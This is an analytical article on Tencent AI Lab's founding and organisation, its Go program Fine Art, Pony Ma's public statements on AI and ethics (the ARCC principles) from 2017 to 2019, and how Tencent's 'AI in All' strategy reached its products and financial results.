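# Pony Ma, Tencent AI Lab and the "AI in All" strategy

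## How Tencent AI Lab was founded and organised

Tencent AI Lab was the central artificial intelligence laboratory of Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), co-founded the company in 1998. Tencent opened the lab in Shenzhen in April 2016 and adopted "AI in All" as a slogan for its whole range of products in November 2017. It dissolved the lab in March 2026, when, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026), it moved some of the staff to the team that builds its Hunyuan models.

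Ma's company depended on messaging and games. According to Tencent's *Annual Report 2016*, WeChat and its mainland version Weixin together had 889 million monthly users at the end of that year, and the older messenger QQ had 869 million. Online games brought in 70.8 billion yuan of the year's 151.9 billion yuan in revenue. Many millions of times a day, a business like this has to choose which article or advertisement to show someone, and machine learning (software that finds its rules in data instead of having a programmer write them) suits that kind of choice. In his chairman's statement of 22 March 2017, Ma named four modest uses for it: personal recommendations, better-aimed advertising, animated face masks for chats, and cheaper customer service. He put machine learning, along with cloud computing, last among six priorities for 2017, and he did not mention the laboratory, which had been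 open for almost a year.

### Research fields and applications

The laboratory worked in four fields, which Tencent describes on a page of its website titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Machine learning covered the general methods used in the other three, including reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Computer vision is the analysis of images and video, from reading printed characters to tracking a moving object. Speech recognition turns speech into text, and Tencent also included the reverse, text-to-speech, in this field. Natural language processing deals with the meaning of written language, as in translation, question answering and chat.

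The laboratory applied its work in these fields to four areas: content, social, games and cloud. Liu Yongsheng, a senior manager at the laboratory, told Synced (2017), a Chinese technology publication, that content meant recommendation and search, social meant chatbots and virtual assistants for WeChat and QQ, games included computer opponents, and cloud meant offering abilities such as face recognition to outside customers. *腾讯AI Lab又添一员猛将 成立西雅图AI实验室* (张, 2017) reported that Yao Xing, the Tencent vice president in charge of the laboratory, named only the first three when he presented its plans on 6 January 2017, and added that Tencent would open its AI tools to outside programmers. By May the company's official list, which appeared beside the laboratory's stated vision, "Make AI Everywhere", included "cloud services".

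### The founding and the first leaders

Preparations began in 2015, according to Synced's *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017), and the laboratory opened without publicity in April 2016. Tencent first publicly confirmed it that December, according to Quartz's *China's Tencent is a sleeping giant in the global artificial intelligence race*. The company placed the laboratory in its Technology and Engineering Group, the division that supplies shared technology to the rest of Tencent, under the group's president, Lu Shan. Wang (2018), a member of the laboratory, called it a "corporate-level AI Lab" on a slide in *AI technology development and applications in healthcare by Tencent*, shown to a United Nations health meeting. It was meant to serve every business group without belonging to any of them.

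Yao ran the laboratory for its first months without a well-known scientist at its head, then recruited Zhang Tong from a rival, Baidu, China's largest search company, where Zhang had led the Big Data Lab. Zhang had a doctorate from Stanford, had worked at IBM and Yahoo, and had taught at Rutgers University. He joined in February 2017, according to TechNode (2019), and Tencent presented him as director on 23 March, at the laboratory's first academic conference. The timing was awkward for Baidu, because news that its chief scientist, Andrew Ng, was resigning had broken the day before.

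On 2 May 2017 Tencent announced a second site for the laboratory, in Seattle, and put Yu Dong in charge of it as the laboratory's deputy director. Yu, who specialised in speech and language, came from Microsoft, where he had been among the first researchers to apply deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) to speech recognition. Fortune's *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push* (2017), based on a Reuters dispatch, reported that he would hire about 20 people. Lu Yanxia, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, thought the site would help Tencent recruit abroad and get closer to American technology, which then led the field.

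In its release about Seattle, Tencent (2017) said the laboratory had more than 50 scientists, and more than 200 engineers to turn research results into applications. At the end of January 2018, when Zhang Tong spoke to a reporter for Asian Scientist's *An AI On The Prize* (2018), the figures were 70 and 300. Wang's slide from September 2018 has the same figures, so either the laboratory had stopped growing or the count was out of date. At every date there were about four engineers to each scientist, although Tencent's executives speak of fundamental research.

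Yao told Synced that Facebook kept its research laboratory and its applied machine learning team as separate departments, while Tencent had combined the two, which he believed worked better than other companies' processes. Zhang Tong said the laboratory supported Tencent's main products, developed techniques in doing so, and then offered the mature ones to a wider public through Tencent's cloud. TechNode reported, citing company executives, that the laboratory had no KPIs, the numerical performance targets by which companies commonly judge a unit. This gave the scientists some freedom but left open how anyone would judge whether the arrangement was working.

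Ma was less involved in founding and organising the laboratory than the usual picture of a founder betting on AI suggests. Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab* credits Yao with initiating it. According to South China Morning Post's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab*, the company's announcement of Zhang's appointment quoted its president, Martin Lau, as saying that Tencent had been developing AI for 18 years. Ma's traceable contribution is an argument for developing technology. Yao attributed to one of Ma's speeches the idea that Chinese internet companies had first grown because of the country's huge population and now depended on technology as well, and added, "This is also why we pay so much attention to AI." Xinhua's *Tencent joins great AI rush* (2017) also reports Ma's warning that companies that fail to create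 technology will lose out. A company-level laboratory presumably needed the chairman's consent, but the accounts of the time show Yao starting it, setting its agenda and speaking for it.

### Youtu Lab and WeChat AI

Tencent already had AI researchers in 2016, and the new laboratory did not absorb them. Youtu Lab, the oldest of the larger teams, specialised in images, especially faces. Wu Yunsheng, a Tencent manager who had worked on QQ's video service and browser, built it from scratch in 2012, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent Cloud's AI business has been adjusted* (2026). By April 2017, the social network Qzone, the online bank WeBank and the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing were using its face recognition. Tencent also announced that month that the system had helped nearly ten families in Fujian province find missing relatives within a day of their disappearance.

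WeChat also did its own AI research. In 2015 it set up a joint laboratory with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) to work on robotics, language, data mining and speech. A 2018 overview on the brokerage Futu's news service also describes a WeChat research centre in Beijing, whose engineers worked on converting voice messages to text and recognising speakers by their voices.

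The three teams belonged to different business groups. Futu's overview puts Youtu in the Social Network Group, the division then responsible for QQ. Four years later, *AI 泅渡* (王, 王 and 王, 2022), a Peking University teaching case about Youtu, listed it under the Cloud and Smart Industries Group. The teams remained separate, with Tencent AI Lab still in the Technology and Engineering Group and WeChat AI in the Weixin Group.

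The teams' subjects overlapped a good deal, although on paper the central laboratory did basic research and the business groups worked on applications. Youtu and Tencent AI Lab both worked on computer vision, and WeChat's teams and Tencent AI Lab both worked on speech and language. Each of the three also offered its own products and services to outside customers, so a company that wanted face recognition from Tencent in 2017 could have approached more than one of them. According to 王 and colleagues, Tencent made its cloud business the single outlet for these products and services only in 2021.

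### Three teams and a Go program

The clearest evidence of this rivalry comes from Ma. He shared a stage with the founders of Baidu and Alibaba at the China IT Summit in Shenzhen, which CGTN's *Chinese Internet leaders get real with AI* dates to 2 April 2017. Li and An (2017) recalled in *Tencent's AI ambition is visible as it challenges Bytedance, Baidu and Alibaba* that Ma conceded Baidu was ahead in AI and mentioned three competing teams inside Tencent, all building programs to play the board game Go. Having three teams gave Tencent several tries at a hard problem, but it meant that scarce specialists did the same work in parallel.

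Li and An name none of the three, but one was presumably the team at Tencent AI Lab, whose Go program Fine Art (in Chinese, Jueyi) had just made headlines. Liu, who led its development, gave a detailed history of the program in an interview with Synced. On 28 January 2016, the month in which Google DeepMind published the design of its Go program AlphaGo in *Nature*, Yao messaged Liu on the company's internal messenger to ask whether he was confident of building a Go program, and suggested beginning with chess if he wasn't. Liu, who knew little about the subject, read up on it over the Chinese New Year holiday and promised a demonstration within a month. The first version, on 4 March, played like a middling amateur. The project became official at the end of March, slightly before the founding of the laboratory that was later credited with it.

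Fine Art followed AlphaGo's published design closely, as Liu acknowledged. It used a policy network to identify promising moves and a value network to estimate each side's chance of winning from the whole board position. Monte Carlo tree search then explored many possible continuations, using the outputs of both networks to select which lines to examine further. The team of 13 trained the system on records of human games and games it played against itself. Liu claimed two advances over the *Nature* paper, a more accurate value network and better ways of generating training games by self-play.

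Tencent also owned a large Go site, Fox Go, a resource most laboratories lacked. Once the program could beat ordinary players, the engineers had trouble telling how strong it was or where it went wrong, so they had it play on the site under false names and asked professionals to review its games for weaknesses. It beat its first professional in August 2016. In November it split two games with the Chinese champion Ke Jie and won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player. By 9 March 2017 it had won 406 of 534 games.

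Ten days later, in Tokyo, Fine Art won the Computer Go UEC Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs. It won all 11 of its games, as Yu (2017) reported, and in the final it beat DeepZenGo, a Japanese program that had taken the cup three times. The field had 30 invited teams, but DeepMind had declined an invitation for AlphaGo, which had by then won 60 straight games against human opponents. The victory therefore showed only that Fine Art was the best of the programs that entered. That was still a considerable feat for 13 people working for about a year, starting from a method someone else had published. Zhang Tong later said that Tencent took on the project because many of its engineers liked Go and the game was a good place to try out ideas that might be useful elsewhere.

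### Whether Tencent had started late

Outside observers in 2017 mostly agreed that Tencent had come late to AI. Zhang Zhuo, a research director at IDC China, told Xinhua that Tencent's move into AI was relatively late compared with its rivals', though he saw investment rising with Zhang Tong's arrival. His colleague Lu Yanxia repeated the judgement about five weeks later in Xinhua's *Tencent launches AI initiative* (2017), but thought Tencent was catching up fast. Zhao Ziming of the consultancy Analysys said the company was keeping a low profile and putting most of its effort into fundamental research.

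The main comparison was with Baidu, which had opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2013 or 2014 (Quartz and Xinhua disagree on the year), well before Tencent had anyone in Seattle. According to Yu, Baidu had spent more than 10 billion yuan on three AI laboratories in recent years. Quartz also compared Tencent with American companies. Facebook had been publishing AI papers since 2014, and Amazon had sold an estimated 11 million Echo voice assistants, while Tencent had no comparable product.

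Quartz qualified this by saying that Tencent was late at least as far as it had discussed its work in public. The qualification matters because Youtu Lab was already five years old. If "late" means late in setting up a central laboratory, hiring famous scientists and talking about it, the analysts were plainly right. The word describes the engineering already going on inside the business groups less accurately. Lau's claim of 18 years of AI development would date the work almost to the company's founding, and can only be true if AI is defined very broadly.

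The same article gave the best reason to expect Tencent to catch up, which was its data from WeChat. People used the app to read, pay, share their location and talk, many of them by voice message, so Tencent had examples of real conversation that a search engine or an online shop would never collect. Tak Lo, who ran an AI start-up programme in Hong Kong, pointed out that nobody types whole conversational phrases into a search box. But having this data did not show that Tencent's teams, which were spread over several business groups, could readily share it or would build something good with it.

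### Robotics X

At Tencent AI Lab's second academic forum, on 15 March 2018, Yao announced another laboratory, Robotics X, in Shenzhen. Asia Times' *Tencent embarks on AI future with 'Robotics X' lab* (2018) placed it in the Technology and Engineering Group, alongside Tencent AI Lab. It also reported that Yao defined robots very broadly, so that a speaker or a pair of glasses might count if it connected the virtual world with the real one. The announcement made robotics one of Tencent's three declared research directions, with general AI and medicine.

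MIT Technology Review thought the choice made sense. Software that can win at Go still struggles with physical objects, and work on that problem can help research on vision and language. Shenzhen was also a manufacturing centre where wages were rising quickly, so manufacturers there had a reason to want more capable machines.

Yao did not name a head for the new laboratory that day, but Chinese media were already reporting that Zhang Zhengyou, a researcher who had spent 20 years at Microsoft, was likely to join it. He joined and became its head. Zhang Tong returned to academia at the end of 2018, after less than two years at Tencent, and Zhang Zhengyou eventually took charge of both laboratories, as Tencent Tech's *Tencent's First T17 Scientist* records.

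## What Pony Ma said about AI from 2017 to 2019

Ma left the laboratory's announcements to his executives. He spoke about AI mostly at summits and business forums, where he appeared alongside other founders and talked about what the technology would do for companies in general. From 2018 he also talked about the harm it could do.

### Four things an AI company needs

At the Shenzhen summit on 2 April 2017, where he mentioned Tencent's three Go teams, Ma also explained what he took AI to be. According to Xinhua's *Chinese Internet giants eye artificial intelligence* (2017), he said that "we" had seen AI only as a way to improve computing, when in fact it could study data by itself and make rules. China Daily's *China's three tech tycoons discuss future of AI in Shenzhen* (2017) paraphrases him as saying that the essence of AI was the speed of that learning.

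He then said that an AI company needs scenarios, big data, computing power and talent. According to CGTN, he said the company's AI ambitions will collapse if any one of the four is missing.

A scenario, or application scenario, is a real product or service that uses an AI technique. It provides a problem worth solving and users whose behaviour shows whether the solution works. Big data provides the examples from which a program learns. Computing power matters because training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers repeatedly until its answers improve, which can take many machines. Talent means the people who choose the method and work out why it fails. According to Tencent IMWeb Frontend Team's *AI Leaders Discuss China’s Opportunities and Challenges*, Ma added that data needs cleaning, labelling (marking what each example shows) and anonymising to protect people's privacy.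 Tencent therefore could not train a program directly on the raw data from its apps.

The list suits Tencent. A start-up with enough money can rent computers and hire researchers, but it can't buy a messaging app with hundreds of millions of users, which provides both scenarios and data. The list leaves out algorithms, which Baidu's founder, Robin Li, named alongside computing power and data in a speech the following year. Perhaps Ma counted them under talent, since good methods were often public by 2017, as AlphaGo's was. Ma seems to have thought that places to use AI were scarcer than ways to build it. "You can't go far unless you have application scenarios for commercialization," he said, in Li and An's account.

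His admission about Baidu seems at odds with this. Li and An quote him as saying that Tencent "still lags far behind", although it had plenty of scenarios and data. Robin Li told the summit that Baidu had set up a deep-learning institute in 2013 and invested heavily in talent, so an early start and good hiring probably explain much of the gap. The admission doesn't refute Ma's list, which names only what a company can't do without, but it suggests that Tencent's scenarios and data had not yet helped it much.

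Robin Li went further that day, calling the internet an appetizer and AI the main course. Synced's *Is Baidu the No. 1 Player on China's National Team* (2017) quotes a fuller version of the remark, in which he compared AI to the industrial revolution. Yet he thought it would take "a long, long time, if ever" for AI to beat human intelligence. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, objected to making machines imitate people. He said that a car that tried to walk on two feet would fail, and that machines should do what people can't. He dismissed AlphaGo's success as a humiliation of humans, two weeks after Tencent's own Go program had won its cup in Tokyo.

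Pony Ma was more hopeful about what programs could learn by practice. He said that if programmers build a simulator, set its parameters and let a program explore and make mistakes, the program will work out how things function, "far exceeding our imagination". He returned to this idea in 2019.

### "AI to handle big data in the cloud"

On 8 September 2017, at a forum at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Ma predicted that all enterprises would share one basic form: "using artificial intelligence (AI) to handle big data in the cloud". China Daily's *Pony Ma, scholars underline tech-driven growth* (2017) also reported that he promised Tencent would invest heavily in all three. Ma was picturing ordinary firms that keep their records in the cloud, on computers rented over the internet, and use software to look for patterns in them.

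That December, Ma gave the example of Sany Heavy Industry, a Chinese maker of construction machinery that had connected 300,000 machines to Tencent's cloud (Huanqiu, *马化腾:腾讯在做“去中心化的赋能者*, 2017). Sany could then track each machine's condition, and it moved from selling equipment to renting it out. The example shows what the cloud and the data contributed, but Ma didn't say what AI had added.

At Tsinghua he also proposed measuring a digital economy's development by its cloud consumption, as economists had used electricity consumption to judge the development of an industrial society. He had already made the comparison in August, when *Cloud Service Consumption Is an Indicator of Digital Economy Development* (Liu, 2017) described Tencent as a late entrant to the cloud market trying to catch up with Alibaba. Earlier that year Tencent had won a government contract in the city of Xiamen by bidding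 0.01 yuan. Measuring development by cloud consumption makes the sales of cloud companies, including Tencent, a sign of national progress.

Tencent Research Institute, the company's policy research arm, then worked with Tencent Cloud to build an index of cloud use for several hundred Chinese cities. Their report, *用云量与数字经济发展报告（2018）* (2018), opens with Ma's comparison. The index gives half its weight to basic resources such as rented servers and storage, 30% to databases, security and other tools, and 20% to finished software. Cities that used more cloud services tended to have larger digital economies, with a correlation of 0.686 (1 would be a perfect match). But the institute took its estimates of the digital economy from another of its own reports, which also tracked cloud use, so the two sets of figures may not be fully independent.

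Cities whose cloud use rose faster did not have significantly faster-growing digital economies. The institute suggested that the effect might take time to appear, and that growth rates vary widely when a city starts from almost nothing. It did find a link across provinces when it looked only at traditional industries.

Internet companies accounted for 79.1% of all cloud use in 2017, and Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen accounted for 65.3%. The index therefore largely measured where internet companies did their computing, and the institute conceded that the cloud had spread through society much less than it had hoped. The index also didn't give AI a separate weight. A company that rented storage without using machine learning would still have raised its city's score, so the index can't show whether enterprises were taking the form that Ma predicted.

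### Partners, healthcare and the Super Brain

Ma and Jack Ma met again at the Fortune Global Forum in Guangzhou on 6 December 2017, a month after Tencent had presented "AI in All" to its partners. Both expected AI to change the world. Ouyang and Ma (2017) report in the China Daily article *Competition growing for internet giants* that Pony Ma singled out healthcare, a market he valued at several hundred billion dollars. He had made a bolder claim in August, that Tencent's image-reading system for early oesophageal cancer was more accurate than manual diagnosis. Liu's report of that remark gives success rates of 10% before and 90% after, but doesn't describe a trial that produced them.

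Pony Ma and Jack Ma disagreed about how a large company should help smaller ones. Jack Ma wanted Alibaba to be an "enabler" that brought small businesses customers and cheap technology. Pony Ma answered that a business that depends on another company for all its sales channels has given up its profit and its destiny. He said Tencent empowered its partners in a decentralised way. He compared this to helping them build a house, which they would then own along with its customers, rather than renting them a shop counter. In Huanqiu's fuller account, he added that they would pay no monthly rent and face no yearly increases.

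Ma's comparison works better for a shop's list of followers on WeChat than for AI. A partner that uses Tencent's face recognition through the cloud doesn't own the model, and Tencent can change the price or withdraw the service. Even the mini programs with which Ma hoped to start this new ecosystem depend on Tencent, because they are small apps that open inside WeChat and can't exist without it.

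He also told the forum that three teams had worked on WeChat at the same time in 2010, and that the group behind QQ's email service won. He thought this kind of competition produced innovation, which may be why he mentioned three rival Go teams in Shenzhen without apologizing for them.

On 23 May 2018, at a Tencent cloud summit, also in Guangzhou, Ma introduced a platform called Super Brain and a "three nets" strategy. The first net connects people, and TechNode (2018) quotes him on extending it from Tencent's ordinary users to the staff of companies and governments. The second connects devices. The third, the "Internet of Intelligence", connects services, and Super Brain was part of this third net. *Tencent Launches Super Brain Platform and “Three Nets” Strategy* (Lu, 2018) says Super Brain would add AI to servers, the cloud and edge devices, which process data on the spot, in all kinds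 of industries.

Lu links the third net to "AI in All" but doesn't quote Ma using the slogan, and reports no new technique behind Super Brain. The speech is better evidence of how Ma planned to sell AI than of research progress. Ma was more specific about WeChat for cars. He said Tencent didn't offer it because it might distract drivers, and that the WeChat group was considering a voice-only version, for which speech recognition would be essential.

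### Four questions in Shanghai

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2018, Tencent's interpreting software captioned Ma's speech in Chinese and translated it into English as he spoke. He pointed out that no human was helping it with his Cantonese-accented Mandarin, and asked the audience to be forgiving. The Chinese text of the speech appears in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*.

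Most of what Ma said continued his earlier themes. He likened competition in AI to the Olympics, in which rivals push one another to do better, and called American technology and Chinese application scenarios natural complements. He also argued that AI mattered to Tencent commercially because it was the key to connecting people, things and services. A network of people alone can have only a few billion members, he said, but one that also includes things and services could reach hundreds of billions.

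He then warned that AI might become a "master key" that released the potential of every earlier tool, and said that criminals in China were already using it to spread viruses less visibly and target online fraud more precisely. He said that security teams would have to change their methods, and that Tencent's were using AI in response. According to Pandaily's *Pony Ma* (2018), he said at another event that year that AI had helped criminal gangs steal user data from company databases, and that Tencent had helped the police act against a platform that used AI to break verification codes.

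Near the end of the Shanghai speech, Pony Ma asked whether AI could be made knowable, controllable, available and reliable, and explained each word with a question or two. Robin Li, who spoke at the same conference, listed four principles, with "safe and controllable" at the top. Jack Ma thought governments should make sure roads were safe and leave it to the market whether driverless cars replaced taxis. Of the three, only Pony Ma asked whether a specific person must still answer for a decision AI has made.

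### From the questions to ARCC

Jason Si, the dean of the Tencent Research Institute, translated Ma's words into English and reordered them as available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The initials, ARCC, sound like "ark", and Si compared the principles to Noah's Ark. The outline the institute published goes well beyond the speech.

| Principle | Ma's question | What the institute asks for |
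|---|---|---|
| Available | Can as many people as possible use AI and share its benefits? | Broad access, respect for human dignity and cultural diversity, and fair algorithms with accurate, representative data |
| Reliable | Can AI repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe and stable? | Thorough testing, protection against cyberattacks, and privacy |
| Comprehensible | Can algorithms become transparent and explainable? | Explanations that suit the audience, information about a system's purpose and limits, and a right to challenge its decisions |
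| Controllable | How can people prevent harm to individuals or humanity, and must a specific person answer for AI's decisions? | Effective human control, benefits that substantially outweigh the risks, and boundaries on use |

The outline adds fairness and privacy, which Ma didn't raise in his four questions. It has no direct counterpart to his question about responsibility. It calls for human control and for relief for victims, but doesn't specify who has to provide the relief. The World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, an essay that explains ARCC with examples from Tencent, credits Ma with proposing the whole "ethical framework", although he supplied the four words and the questions and the institute wrote the answers.

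None of the answers includes a standard for deciding whether a system passes. Systems must be tested until they meet "reasonable expectations of performance", but the outline doesn't specify whose expectations, or what happens to a product that falls short. Benefits must outweigh risks, but there is no method for weighing them. The entry on boundaries states only that someone should define them, and lists no use of AI that Tencent would refuse. The outline also includes "political security" under one principle and freedom of expression under another, without specifying which takes priority if they conflict.

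The essay's most specific example is about self-driving cars. Tencent had driven them for more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before it got a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. This was a real precaution, but a regulator couldn't tell from the distance alone how often the cars made mistakes, or how many mistakes would have been too many.

ARCC also lacks enforcement, and the institute was open about this. It calls ethics "just the beginning" of a spectrum that runs from self-regulation through binding standards to criminal and international law, and the essay places ARCC at the voluntary end. The outline lists audits and ethics boards as "potential mechanisms". The essay mentions ethics boards at Google and Microsoft, but none at Tencent.

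Ma himself asked for more than voluntary rules. In March 2019, as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, he submitted a proposal on the ethics of technology. *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (Chen, 2019) summarises the proposal, which called for ethics reviews and industry standards, safety standards for AI applications, legal action against new crimes that involve data and AI, and a common global ethical framework. These measures would give outsiders some power over companies like Tencent, which ARCC does not, though Ma left the content of the standards to others. On 6 May, he told a conference on China's digital development that he hoped "tech for good" would become Tencent's vision and mission. He also said that technology should solve the problems its development creates.

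### Global governance and general AI

Ma returned to the Shanghai conference on 29 August 2019, during the trade dispute between the United States and China. According to *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (Qiu, 2019), he said that no country had all the resources, technologies and abilities needed for a new industrial revolution, and that splitting industries and technologies apart would harm humanity in the long run. He called for global governance and cooperation, and for a code of ethical self-discipline among companies. Shine, a Shanghai news site, also quotes him as welcoming a consensus on governance among government agencies, academics and others. Principles that the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) had published in English that June likewise called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

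Ma's argument supports international cooperation better than it supports international governance. If research and supply chains cross borders, cutting them hurts everyone, especially a Chinese company like Tencent with a laboratory in Seattle. But countries can trade chips and share research without agreeing on what AI may do. Common rules have to be justified separately, for example by the fact that a fraud technique invented in one country can reach victims in all the others. Ma's remarks on crime the year before could have supported that argument.

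In the same speech he argued that AI was moving from "specialist" to "generalist", citing the program Tencent had built to play its battle game Honour of Kings. He said the game had a decision complexity of 10 to the power of 20,000 (Qiu garbles the figure, but uSMART's *马化腾:人工智能正在不断向人类社会靠近* (2019) gives it correctly). If AI could cope with anything in a virtual world, he said, its prospects in the physical world were worth looking forward to. Shen reported for TechNode that he called simulation a crucial step towards artificial general intelligence, a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. He had made the same point about a simulator in 2017, but Honour of Kings was a better example.

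A program can't check all 10 to the power of 20,000 possible sequences, but the size of that number doesn't show how much the program has to understand. Someone who presses one of ten buttons 20,000 times has just as many possible sequences to choose from, and the game is trivial if the same button is always best. Harry Shum of Microsoft, who presented a mahjong program at the same conference, gave a better account of what makes a game hard. He said that mahjong involves chance and that players have to guess at what they can't see.

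Honour of Kings has such difficulties too, because neither team can see everything the other does. But a program learning the game practises in the same environment where it will later compete. The rules stay fixed, every match ends with a clear winner, and losing a match does almost no harm. Hospitals and busy streets lack these conditions. Tencent made the same distinction in a slide presentation about its AI work, stating that AI could not yet solve "difficult, complex" problems and listing real environments with "undefined conditions" as the next step.

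The word "generalist" is also a poor fit, because a program that beats professionals at one game is still a specialist, however hard the game. Better evidence for Ma's claim would have been a single program that learned Honour of Kings and then learned Go, or a warehouse job, with little new training.

His argument does support using simulators for training. Su Kuifeng, who ran Tencent's work on self-driving cars, had said in 2017 that the company would train its prediction and decision software on simulation platforms and draw on data from real driving. How well that works depends on how closely the simulator resembles the road, which engineers can check. The speech was at best half right as a forecast of how general AI would arrive. Developers trained the general-purpose systems of the following years, including Tencent's Hunyuan models, first on enormous amounts of text and later in simulated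 environments to teach them to carry out tasks.

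## How "AI in All" put AI into Tencent's products

Tencent held its seventh annual partner conference in Chengdu on 8 and 9 November 2017. According to Tencent (2017), more than 10,000 partners and industry experts attended. The company reported there on its open platform, which gives outside developers access to its technology, users and funding. The official theme was "Open - Creation", and the largest sums on offer were for content. Tencent promised writers, video makers and other creators 10 billion yuan in shared revenue, plus industry resources it valued at another 10 billion yuan.

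Tencent's slogan for the technology was "AI in All", which meant adding AI to businesses that already made money. Baidu was staking the company on AI, and Zhu gives its slogan as "All In AI" in *Tencent's plan to take AI everywhere*.

Li and An credit the slogan to the company without naming a speaker. In its English-language release, Tencent called AI "a strategic initiative and essential technology" but left the slogan out. Ma had published an open letter to partners on 30 October, and TechNode (2017) listed its seven themes. "AI in All" isn't one of them, though Ma discussed AI under "cloud sharing", arguing that wider use of the cloud would give AI more data. *Tencent to Introduce Decentralized Smart Retail Solution, Says Founder Pony Ma* (Dou, 2017) is mostly about Ma's plans for shops. These accounts give no reason to credit the slogan to Ma.

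Tencent put "AI in All" into practice in products launched in Chengdu, including AI in Car, a system for connected cars, and Dingdang, a voice assistant for speakers, cameras and other devices. Both used AI to give people a new way to reach services that Tencent already ran. Gasgoo's *Tencent releases connected vehicle ecosystem AI in Car* (2017) names GAC, Changan, Geely and BYD among the first carmakers to sign up for AI in Car. According to China Daily's *Tencent to step up AI-related efforts*, cars with the system would work out the best route, order meals and find parking with little help from the driver. With Dingdang, someone listening to an audiobook on a speaker could ask the assistant to send the book to their phone.

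### Research, products, then outside developers

Tencent also presented a three-step roadmap, which Li and An describe as basic research, building application scenarios, and opening AI technologies to others.

For the first step, Tencent already had more than 80 papers at leading academic conferences. It also started a fellowship for doctoral students around the world, who would receive a scholarship and do research at Tencent AI Lab on real problems and data.

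The second step was to use the research in Tencent's own products, but by November 2017 the laboratory had not got very far. Zhu reported that its results were in use in Tencent's cloud and app store, and would reach the social and games businesses "soon". Games alone brought in 41% of Tencent's revenue that year. The app store, which had more than 200 million active users, used machine learning to recommend apps based on people's habits. Other teams had already put AI into the social products. Youtu Lab, for example, had added face recognition to Qzone.

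The third step was to give partners and smaller companies the algorithms, data and models behind basic AI abilities. Developers would use them through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request work from another. Zhang Tong said that Tencent would gradually open its platform to partners in medicine, retail, manufacturing and transport, starting in 2018. This order makes sense because Tencent could find a technique's faults in its own apps before selling it. But success with Tencent's users is weak evidence that a technique will work in a factory or a hospital, where the data are different and mistakes are more serious.

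Tencent announced an "AI Ecological Plan" to carry out the third step. It would share 100 AI technologies, nurture 100 AI start-ups, support 300 start-up projects with cloud services and a million yuan of assistance, and "empower" 1,000 partners. Li and An give no deadline for any of these targets.

Only the first target has anything like a result. By September 2018 Tencent was offering developers more than 100 AI interfaces, but one technology can provide several interfaces. For example, Wang Yachen's 2019 slide presentation for Tencent Cloud, *AI在腾讯DC与IoT网络中的应用*, listed separate services for reading business cards, bank cards, identity documents and handwriting, all forms of character recognition.

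The start-up target is harder to check. Tencent said in Chengdu that thousands of start-ups had participated in its AI Accelerator, a support programme it had launched earlier that year. If they had all received real help, Tencent would have passed its target of 100 before announcing it, so the figure presumably includes applicants. Ma's statement as chairman in Tencent's *2018 Annual Report* does not report progress on any of the four targets, and it is unknown whether Tencent met the other three.

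### What the annual results show

Tencent's filings are a more consistent measure of how far AI had spread. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2016* (2017) describes the company's plans for AI with the words "We intend to use machine learning", followed by the same four uses that Ma listed in his chairman's statement. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2017* (2018) reports AI in use in more places.

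| Use of AI | Results for 2016 | Results for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Content recommendations | Intended | Part of Tencent's content services |
| Advertising | Intended, for better targeting | In use for targeting |
| Chat effects | Intended, as animated face masks | Face swaps and video filters in QQ |
| Customer service | Intended, to save costs | Not mentioned |
| Financial services | Not mentioned | Named as a core use |
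| Medical imaging | Not mentioned | In close to 100 hospitals |
| Translation | Not mentioned | Software from Tencent AI Lab |
| Retail | Not mentioned | Part of a package for shops |

Some of this growth came only from relabelling existing features as AI. Elsewhere in its results for 2016, Tencent reported that its news app Kuaibao already offered "highly personalised" reading, that recommendations had increased traffic in its browser, and that it had improved its advertising algorithms. QQ already had tools for beautifying faces and animated stickers for video. Tencent did not call any of these AI at the time. Medical imaging and translation are better evidence that AI actually spread, since they were new kinds of product for the company.

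Tencent's filings don't show how much money AI earned. They divide its 2017 revenue of 237.8 billion yuan into value-added services (mainly games and digital content), online advertising, and "others", with no line for AI. An effect is most likely in advertising. Revenue from social and other advertising rose by 65% to 25.6 billion yuan, which Tencent attributed partly to better targeting. But that year it also put more advertisements into WeChat's Moments feed in some of China's largest cities and let smaller WeChat accounts carry advertisements. Both changes would have raised revenue even without better algorithms.

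The 2018 cloud figures don't isolate AI's contribution either. Cloud revenue more than doubled to 9.1 billion yuan, about 3% of Tencent's total, but customers were also paying for storage, computing and security. For the same year, Tencent said that new AI filters and stickers for video chat had increased the number of short videos shared by young QQ users by more than 50%. However, it had also improved QQ's video recording, and it compared the result only with the year before, so the filters and stickers may account for only part of the increase.

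### The open AI platform

On 18 September 2018, Tencent launched its open AI platform at the Shanghai conference. Ma had put his four questions to the conference the day before, in a speech in which he called AI, big data and cloud computing "a new form of infrastructure". According to South China Morning Post's *Tencent releases open platform to help drive AI projects at other companies*, the platform offered work from Tencent AI Lab, WeChat and the company's computer vision centre, and customers would reach it through Tencent Cloud. Early users applied it to reading handwritten documents and identifying details in garment manufacturing. The newspaper, which Alibaba owned, noted that Alibaba had launched its own AI services earlier.

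Hou Xiaonan, who ran the platform, saw a large potential market. He said fewer than 15% of companies had adopted AI and 53% had not digitized their operations at all.

Zhao (2018) reported that the platform received more than 100 million calls a day during its test period. A call is a single request, such as asking whether a photo contains a face. If five million people each took 20 photos a day with a face-detection app, that app alone would account for 100 million daily calls. The total doesn't show how many customers there were, whether they paid, or how many of the calls came from Tencent's own apps.

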